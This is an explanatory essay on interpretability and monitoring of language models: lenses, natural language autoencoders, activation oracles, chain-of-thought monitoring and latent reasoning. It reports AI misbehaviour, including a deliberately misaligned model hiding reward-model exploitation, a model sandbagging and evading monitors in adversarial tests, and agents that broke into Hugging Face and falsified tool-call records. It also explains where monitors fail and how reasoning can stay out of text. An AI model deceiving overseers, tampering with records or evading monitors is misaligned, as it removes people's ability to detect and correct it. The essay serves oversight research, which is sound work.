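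A list of words also has no grammar. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any sign of how the model relates them. In a plan, those relations can matter most. "Delete", "backup" and "first" could describe deleting the backup first or making a backup before deleting anything.

In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's readings are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. One experiment suggests that the boundary between noisy and readable layers is partly real. The researchers gave the model blends of two country names and measured, without the lens, which country each activation resembled. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it switched sharply from one country to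 the other. This shows that the model's processing changes at that depth, but it doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers.

### If a word is missing, is the model not using it?

When a model wraps text at a fixed width, it has to keep track of how long the current line is. The researchers tested whether this count appears in the J-space by giving Sonnet 4.5 the same kind of passage with three different tasks:

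- **Continue the passage.** The model broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the break.
- **Say how many characters the line has.** Numbers now appeared in the lists. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.
- **Give the first letter of that number.** Numbers appeared at even more positions. The swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", the first letter of any number in the sixties.

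The pattern held across 11 passages. In the first task, the model used a quantity that the lens did not show, so the model may be using a concept even when the lens does not show the word for it.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks like line breaking automatic, so one could argue that these tasks don't count as reasoning. But they also suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of "automatic" in a language model. Under that definition, the claim that all deliberate reasoning passes through the J-space would be true whatever the model did. To test the claim, researchers need a separate way to decide which computations are deliberate. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

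The inference is especially risky for a plan the model has practised. If training rewarded a harmful sequence of actions often enough, the model might carry it out as automatically as it wraps a line. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility. The lens has revealed unspoken strategies in their alignment tests, but they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

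Someone reading the J-space may also look at the wrong token. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any one comma, and only one or two at a single layer. But attention lets a model retrieve information from any earlier position, so it doesn't need to keep a whole plan in the J-space from one token to the next. An empty reading halfway through a task could mean that the model stored the relevant part of the plan at an earlier token and has not yet retrieved it.

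A listed word may also have no role in what the model is doing. When researchers showed the model a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lists whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the wrong language in the first task, but it still wrote fluent Spanish in the second. In a separate test, just mentioning a concept put it in the J-space on most trials, nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Researchers therefore need an intervention to learn whether the model is using a listed word.

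Despite these failures, researchers can still draw a narrower inference. Suppose a question needs an intermediate concept with a one-token name, and the lens reliably shows that concept on similar questions. If the lens doesn't show it at any middle layer or any relevant token, the model is probably reaching its answer in some other way. Researchers can make this argument for spiders and webs because they know which word to expect, which they usually don't for an unfamiliar plan.

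### Outside assessments

Gurnee and colleagues designed many of their experiments around global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory's best-known neural version. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the J-space a landmark finding. They compare several results directly to human conscious access, including the model's ability to bring the length of a line into the J-space when a task calls for it.

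Dehaene and Naccache compare the model with people, who often explain their actions with accounts that don't match what their brains did. They suspect that the J-space has a similar gap, though they say the evidence isn't yet sufficient. They cite the earlier finding that Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. The sum in Sonnet 4.5 fits this suspicion, since the J-space contained the result of the first addition but not the steps that produced it. A J-lens reading may therefore be closer to what the model could report than to a full record of what it did, which is another reason for caution about reading plans from it.

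Dehaene and Naccache also doubted that content enters the J-space in the all-or-nothing way the theory predicts, and they thought 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Later experiments partly answered both points. Blended country names produced a sharp switch, and lists of unrelated words showed that many of the 25 vectors describe the same few ideas. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space has limited capacity but still consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace. Their review is not fully independent, because they discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, one of its authors, before it was finished, and it changed partly in response to their questions.

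The main results come from Claude models, which outside researchers cannot inspect. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the release of code for the method and a demonstration on open models, built with Neuronpedia. Neel Nanda's commentary in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

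Replicating the general method would not settle whether it can find plans in open models. In the earlier rhyme experiments, most of the open models did not rely on the line break to choose their rhyme, even when a probe could read the rhyme there. If the J-lens listed no rhyme word at the line break, the reason might be that the model had no plan there, not that the lens missed one.

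## Can a second model put the activations into sentences?

A list of words such as "delete", "backup" and "first" doesn't show what a model intends to do first, but a sentence could. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), trains one copy of a language model to describe another copy's activations in English. The descriptions need no labelling, but they can be fluent and false, and the training does not directly penalise falsehood.

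### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An NLA involves three copies of the same model. The target stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. One round of training works as follows:

1. The researchers run text through the target and save the activation, h, at one token and one layer. For most of their NLAs, this layer is about two-thirds of the way through the network.
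2. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It never sees the text that the target was reading. It writes a description, z, of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads z and outputs a vector, ĥ.
4. The verbaliser's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so it is highest when the two vectors match. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions that earn high rewards more likely. The reconstructor's weights also change to reduce the error.

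The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. As a hypothetical example, if the average squared distance from the activations to h̄ is 0.5 and to their reconstructions is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

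An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training on these summaries gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions sound like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because the verbaliser learned to imitate guesses that Opus made from the text alone.

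The researchers also tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. Scores generally rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks measure whether training makes the descriptions more informative, not whether an NLA reveals anything that the text doesn't.

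### Editing a plan in English

The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet from the earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference, Δ, to the target's activation at the line break:

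new h = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or higher, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

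The added vector might simply promote the word "mouse", whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting vector, odd numbers became much more common. The edit didn't name the answer, so the description must have captured something that influenced the choice. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and it did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

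These experiments support the parts of the descriptions that the researchers edited. Other parts were false. For example, the description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

### Why a false description can earn a high score

The verbaliser's reward depends only on how closely the reconstructor's output matches the original activation vector. When the target model processes a text about a Korean dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king whom the text never mentions. Inventing the name barely lowers the reward if the reconstructor produces nearly the same vector with or without it.

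Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an earlier system of the same kind picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better.

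In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much individual claims affect the score. Using a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general subject. The 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses real dependence. Even if the true share were several times higher, the score would reveal little about most individual claims.

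The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code. This happened in all five standard training runs in Dingeto's experiments with synthetic stories, where he knew every fact. The verbaliser wrote false details that the reconstructor had learned to use as signals. A separately trained reconstructor depended on these details far less when given the same descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code based on exact wording or order. A code like Dingeto's could survive these changes, though, because translating a false detail into French preserves it.

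### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The researchers also tested whether NLAs could help an investigator find a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that an earlier team had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. That team first trained it on invented documents about 52 such flaws, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, then trained it to act on 47 of them and conceal why.

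An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned this model and inspected its activations. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model's odd behaviours came from its knowledge of flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

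This is an improvement, but an investigator would still miss the motive in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA helped agents connect the behaviours to a common cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. When agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, searching them worked well and the NLA added nothing.

It is also unclear whether the NLA's information came from the activation or from its own weights. The researchers trained it on generic text, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some information about the invented documents. An auditor benefits either way, but information from the weights would be weaker evidence that the target was using the idea at that moment.

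### Did Claude Opus 4.6 know it was being tested?

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested. This matters because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In a simulation that gave Opus a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model declined and did not mention suspecting a test, but an NLA description from the same transcript read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

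For a broader measurement, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never stated any awareness, and stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. Some of the rates were:

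| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding problems) | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

A transcript counts if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so the measure is sensitive to small error rates. If the method wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. The low rates in ordinary use are therefore important evidence that the higher rates aren't just noise.

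Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when that belief should have changed. They compared evaluations with real use. They also made test prompts more realistic, which lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. Finally, they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, which raised measured awareness, while subtracting the vector lowered it. This last check shows that an NLA can report a concept that researchers have inserted, which is easier than showing that the concept was there naturally.

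The researchers conclude that NLAs can detect unstated awareness, but they use the percentages only for comparisons. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than stated awareness, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens could miss the few sentences in which the model voiced its suspicion. Even the descriptions from tokens next to those sentences showed no sign of the suspicion.

### Asking a question instead

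An NLA's description may leave out what an investigator wants to know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer specific questions about activations, such as whether a statement is true or which word a model is hiding.

An activation oracle receives a question along with placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After an early layer, the program adds each activation, v, to the oracle's own vector, h, at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

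new h = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Unlike an NLA, the oracle learns from examples with known answers. Its training set had about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in predicting the text before or after an activation. The prediction exercises need no human labels because the answer is in the text.

The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind. They also take little compute to train. Training one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 took 90 hours on a single high-end chip. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma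 3 took 576 chip-hours, or a day and a half on 16 chips.

A question can also suggest its own answer. If an investigator asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible reply without drawing on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an NLA that mentions Russian without being asked about it. When they turned their own verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question could shift scores by 10%.

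*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, which makes it hard to tell whether the oracle has learned anything about the target's processing. A LessWrong post, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports a test in which an oracle had to predict whether a model was about to answer A or B. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

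### Which claims can a reader trust?

NLAs often invent details, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the claims with the text Opus 4.6 had been processing. Broad claims about the text's subject were more often true than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. Removing a true claim tended to make the reconstruction worse than removing a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

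The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and check them by other methods. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the tool's different result. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this, showing features for "ends with 91" on the original problem.

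The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. NLA descriptions of activations from well before the reply suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

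These checks concern facts about text, arithmetic or training data. A claim about what a model believes is harder to verify, and a low error rate for one kind of claim wouldn't guarantee a low rate for the other.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims by having another model reward accurate statements and penalise inaccurate ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague.

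### Choosing a layer and paying for the reading

An NLA can miss information that the model represents at another layer. In the auditing test, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. The outputs of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network described particular behaviours, but not the reward-model flaws that explained those behaviours.

Bazzani and Mossing addressed this by feeding activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B into the verbaliser at once. It became better at reporting concepts they had inserted at an early layer and at finding some secret words. On their other tests, it did about as well as the original or better.

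An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts and for monitoring a large model throughout its training.

One way to save money is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the result. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helped reveal when Qwen3-8B was making up information, because signs of it appeared throughout the invented passage. But averaging made secret words harder to find, because signs of them appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply. A brief sign of a plan could get lost in the same way.

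An auditor may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly modified versions of their original models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

### Does a description add anything to the transcript?

The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might recover the subject of a text from an activation and then infer what reasoning a model would probably do when processing that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could describe reasoning that the target never did. They suspect that the risk is smaller than when the target is asked a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives only one activation instead of the whole conversation.

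Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that NLAs can reveal what a model can't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group, native language or historical period, using 32 wordings of the prompt. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model could get the information without NLAs. However, an auditor studying the most capable models may not have a stronger model to use.

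A harder test is whether descriptions help explain why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function with inputs named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

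They then asked Opus 4.8 to predict from a transcript whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE did not improve its predictions. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases where the edit mattered. Three of the four researchers had also worked on NLAs, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the negative result.

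Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which this test doesn't measure. But results from the later study also cast doubt on how much they help with that. Its researchers gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour in four of the original NLA case studies, without the explanation. In at least 60% of attempts, a model's first three guesses included the explanation the NLA had suggested. For the rhyming couplet, one model guessed it in 8 of 10 attempts and the other in all 10.

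NLAs and oracles have done better on models with implanted secrets, where a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt stands out in a description. In the prediction test, the cause was usually something in the prompt, and it was hard to tell which part mattered. The researchers consider the failure a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether unstated awareness of a test made a model behave well, because there may be no clean prompt edit that would settle them.

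## Why is a long task harder to explain than a line of verse?

The plans in the earlier examples were short, such as a rhyme a few words ahead or the next result in a sum. Developers now give models tasks that last for hours or days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 copies of the model worked on the proof and more than 1,000 spent eight days on a prototype operating system.

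In work like this, the model acts as an agent. It writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads that result before writing the next command.

Suppose an agent has to move a company's data to a new server. It reasons in writing that it should copy the files before deleting the old ones, saves a list of steps in a file, and sends some of the steps to a second agent. An hour later a copy fails, so the first agent rewrites the list. By then, parts of the plan are in the written reasoning, the file and the message, and only the current step may be active inside the model. The second agent's activations come from a separate run, so it has only the information in the message. If the text grows too long for the model to read at once, the program has to drop or summarise the oldest part, and the first agent then also depends on its own notes.

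In the "rabbit" couplet, researchers could look for the plan at the line break. A long task has no such place, and the agent's plan near the end may differ from the one it started with.

### One graph for each token

An attribution graph explains one output token. In March 2025, Anthropic said that understanding the circuits in its graphs took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. If an agent wrote 100,000 tokens in a run, explaining all of them at three hours per graph would take 300,000 hours, or 150 years of full-time work for one person.

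Computing the graphs takes much less time. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two for each, so one machine could produce 100,000 of them in 70 to 140 days, and many machines could share the work. But their prompts were short, and a graph for a token near the end of a long run has to cover far more text. The figures below combine numbers for two models from earlier sections: the 235 active features per token of the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder and the 204,800 residual-stream numbers per token of Qwen3-14B.

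| | Prompt of 50 tokens | Run of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active features behind the last token | 11,750 | 23.5 million |
| Possible pairs of features | 69 million | 276 trillion |
| Residual stream, at two bytes per number | 20 megabytes | 41 gigabytes |

Many pairs of features can't be connected, because a feature can affect only features in later layers, at the same position in the text or a later one. Even so, the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so 2,000 times as much text gives 4 million times as many pairs.

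An investigator doesn't need to explain every token and could study only the points where the agent issues a command. At the same rate, 200 of those would take 600 hours. But each graph traces back only as far as the tokens in the text, and in a long run the model wrote many of those tokens itself. If a graph traces a delete command back to the words "remove old server" in the agent's list, it doesn't show why the agent put them there. Explaining that takes a second graph, perhaps for a token 60,000 tokens earlier, and may then require a third.

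Each graph also loses some of the path to error nodes. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. If every graph in a chain traced the same share and the shares multiplied, two graphs would account for 37% of the influence and three for 23%. The real figures could be higher or lower, but a plan that the agent wrote down and reread several times is harder to follow than one that stayed in the activations of a single prompt.

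Random sampling also makes a long task harder to explain. If a model gives "copy" a probability of 60% and "delete" a probability of 30%, a graph can explain those probabilities but not which word the sampling rule picked. An unlikely pick in a couplet changes a line, but an agent that deletes a file at the start of a run faces different problems for the rest of it.

### How far automation has cut the cost

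The clearest evidence of what automated analysis can do comes from text rather than activations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

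If a typical transcript had 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it. Reading all 1,300 would take 65 working years. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had AI agents do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 in free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript if all the credits went to this work. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

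Automation therefore made the reading possible, but people still had a lot to check. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

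The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent's summary did not make clear that the behaviour it described was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though no person could have done the work in the time available.

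All the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident they would have noticed.

Automated reading of activations is less advanced. Researchers can do some of the work once per model and reuse it on every run. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that Goodfire's essay on readable neurons covers models with up to trillions of parameters, but that its figures come from "preliminary audits" and its one graph of a trillion-parameter model shows "a hand-picked slice". Even with a complete set of labels, investigators would still have to work out how the labelled parts combined in a particular run.

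Natural language autoencoders automate interpreting a particular run, but using them to describe every token of a long transcript is impractical. Someone would still have to check the descriptions for invented details.

### Why developers read the written reasoning

An agent already writes its chain of thought in words, so a second model can read it while the agent works. This takes much less work than describing activations. In 13 evaluations across 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone.

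The structure of language models is another reason to expect useful reasoning in the text. In an ordinary language model, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but only upwards through the layers. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a token. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so a chain of dependent steps that needs more than 40 layers has to pass through the text. Hard problems therefore put pressure on a model to write down intermediate results.

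The argument has two limits. The model could write its results in a form that no reader recognises, and it can make a simple decision within the layers it has. A long task includes many simple decisions, such as whether to mention a failed test.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, across most output lengths.

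OpenAI also ran adversarial tests that pushed Astra to evade the monitors. Astra deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These tests measure what Astra can do when told to hide, not how often it hides unprompted.

OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, which here means hiding reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. It therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument about layers, because a model that can't hide its reasoning in text can hide only what it can work out without text. The finding is less reassuring for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, since any one of them might need little reasoning.

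OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, Astra's lower monitorability makes this result harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved in 50 tasks with the monitor still catching 80%, or in 100 tasks with the monitor catching only 40%. Both cases would produce the same number of flags, though OpenAI also has a separate set of alignment evaluations that favour Astra.

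Longer runs also produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless step in 10,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag at least one step in 39% of harmless 5,000-step runs (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but would be more likely to miss a brief sign of a plan.

According to the commentator thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, but not strong enough to invalidate the company's arguments about risk. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to Lindsey, so a monitor that reads only text has less to work with, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

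### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some models can carry out long chains of steps without writing tokens. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta described one way to do this, called Coconut. Normally, a program turns the model's last vector into a token, and the next forward pass starts from that token. Coconut skips the token and feeds the vector back in as the next input, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer without appearing in the text.

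A vector can hold much more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most log₂(150,000), or about 17 bits. A vector of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 81,920 bits. A model can't use all of that capacity for meaningful information, but even a small part of it would exceed what a monitor could read from one token.

Hao and colleagues decoded some of Coconut's internal steps. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to give his total weekly distance. When they converted the model's first internal step, a vector, into token scores, the top tokens included both "180" (3 × 60) and "9" (3 × 3). Either product is a valid first step towards 540. The vector seemed to hold both, whereas written reasoning would have had to start with one of them.

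This was a favourable case for interpretation. The underlying model was GPT-2, and the researchers first trained it on written steps, then gradually replaced those steps with vectors, so the vectors were likely to resemble the words they replaced. The researchers also knew what the intermediate results should be.

Another design, recurrent depth, sends each token through the same block of layers many times. Huginn, an open model from 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers, then a block of four that can repeat, then two more. With 32 repeats, a single pass goes through

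2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers

This weakens the structural argument for monitoring text, because the model can take many more steps before it has to write anything.

In 2025, Wenquan Lu and colleagues looked for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn. They used the logit lens and a similar method to track the ranks of intermediate and final results in arithmetic problems. They found little evidence of a readable sequence of steps, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Huginn may still have taken such steps, because the logit lens can fail in the earlier layers of ordinary models too. A method that accounts for what the remaining repeats do to a vector might work better.

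The question now affects a widely used model, GPT-6 Astra, which uses recurrent depth. OpenAI maintains that the technique has little or nothing to do with the fall in monitorability. Some outside commentators doubt this, but they can't test it without comparing Astra with a version trained without recurrent depth, and OpenAI hasn't released the parameters of either model.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could examine

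The investigation of the July incident shows what evidence is available when an unexplained plan has real consequences. The investigators had unusually good access for outside reviewers. They visited OpenAI three times, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and received raw chains of thought, which companies often withhold.

Their second main source was a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. It contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, which had to be reassembled from 1.2 million entries. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could follow an idea from one transcript to another. They could not have done this from activations alone, because no single model run contained the whole exchange.

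The investigators measured how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but the records covered only a bit over 90% of that activity because most transcripts had small gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

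Some of the agents had tampered with the records, so the records could not be fully trusted. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, which showed a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. Automated analysis makes this worse, because an agent that misses a false entry can repeat it in a summary that looks sound.

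The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say that, apart from this limit and any other removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The main model, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. Henry quotes METR as saying that it could not query this model and that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers could not either. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access to it. Henry also searched METR's 91 pages and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

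Without access to the model, the investigators could not run two kinds of experiment. One was to restart an agent just before a decision, remove one message from the text, and see whether the decision changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used edits of this kind to find the causes of unexpected behaviour. Without such a test, an investigator knows what an agent wrote before it acted but not what it would have done if a message had been missing.

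The second experiment would have been to recover the activations, which don't have to be saved while the model is working. Someone with the transcript and the parameters could run the text through the model again and record a close copy of the original activations. For a model the size of Qwen3-14B, 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each would produce about a petabyte of data, so the researchers would have to select passages. They would also need the exact text the model had before it at each point, because any gap or false entry would alter the result.

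It is unclear how much the activations would have added. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its pragmatic turn, it said that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those that involve agents and long chains of thought. Henry, who develops probes for reading concepts from activations, accepts that immature tools are partly why nobody read the model's activations. He still thinks it would have been valuable to monitor the agents without relying on their own text, particularly when some of them were altering it.

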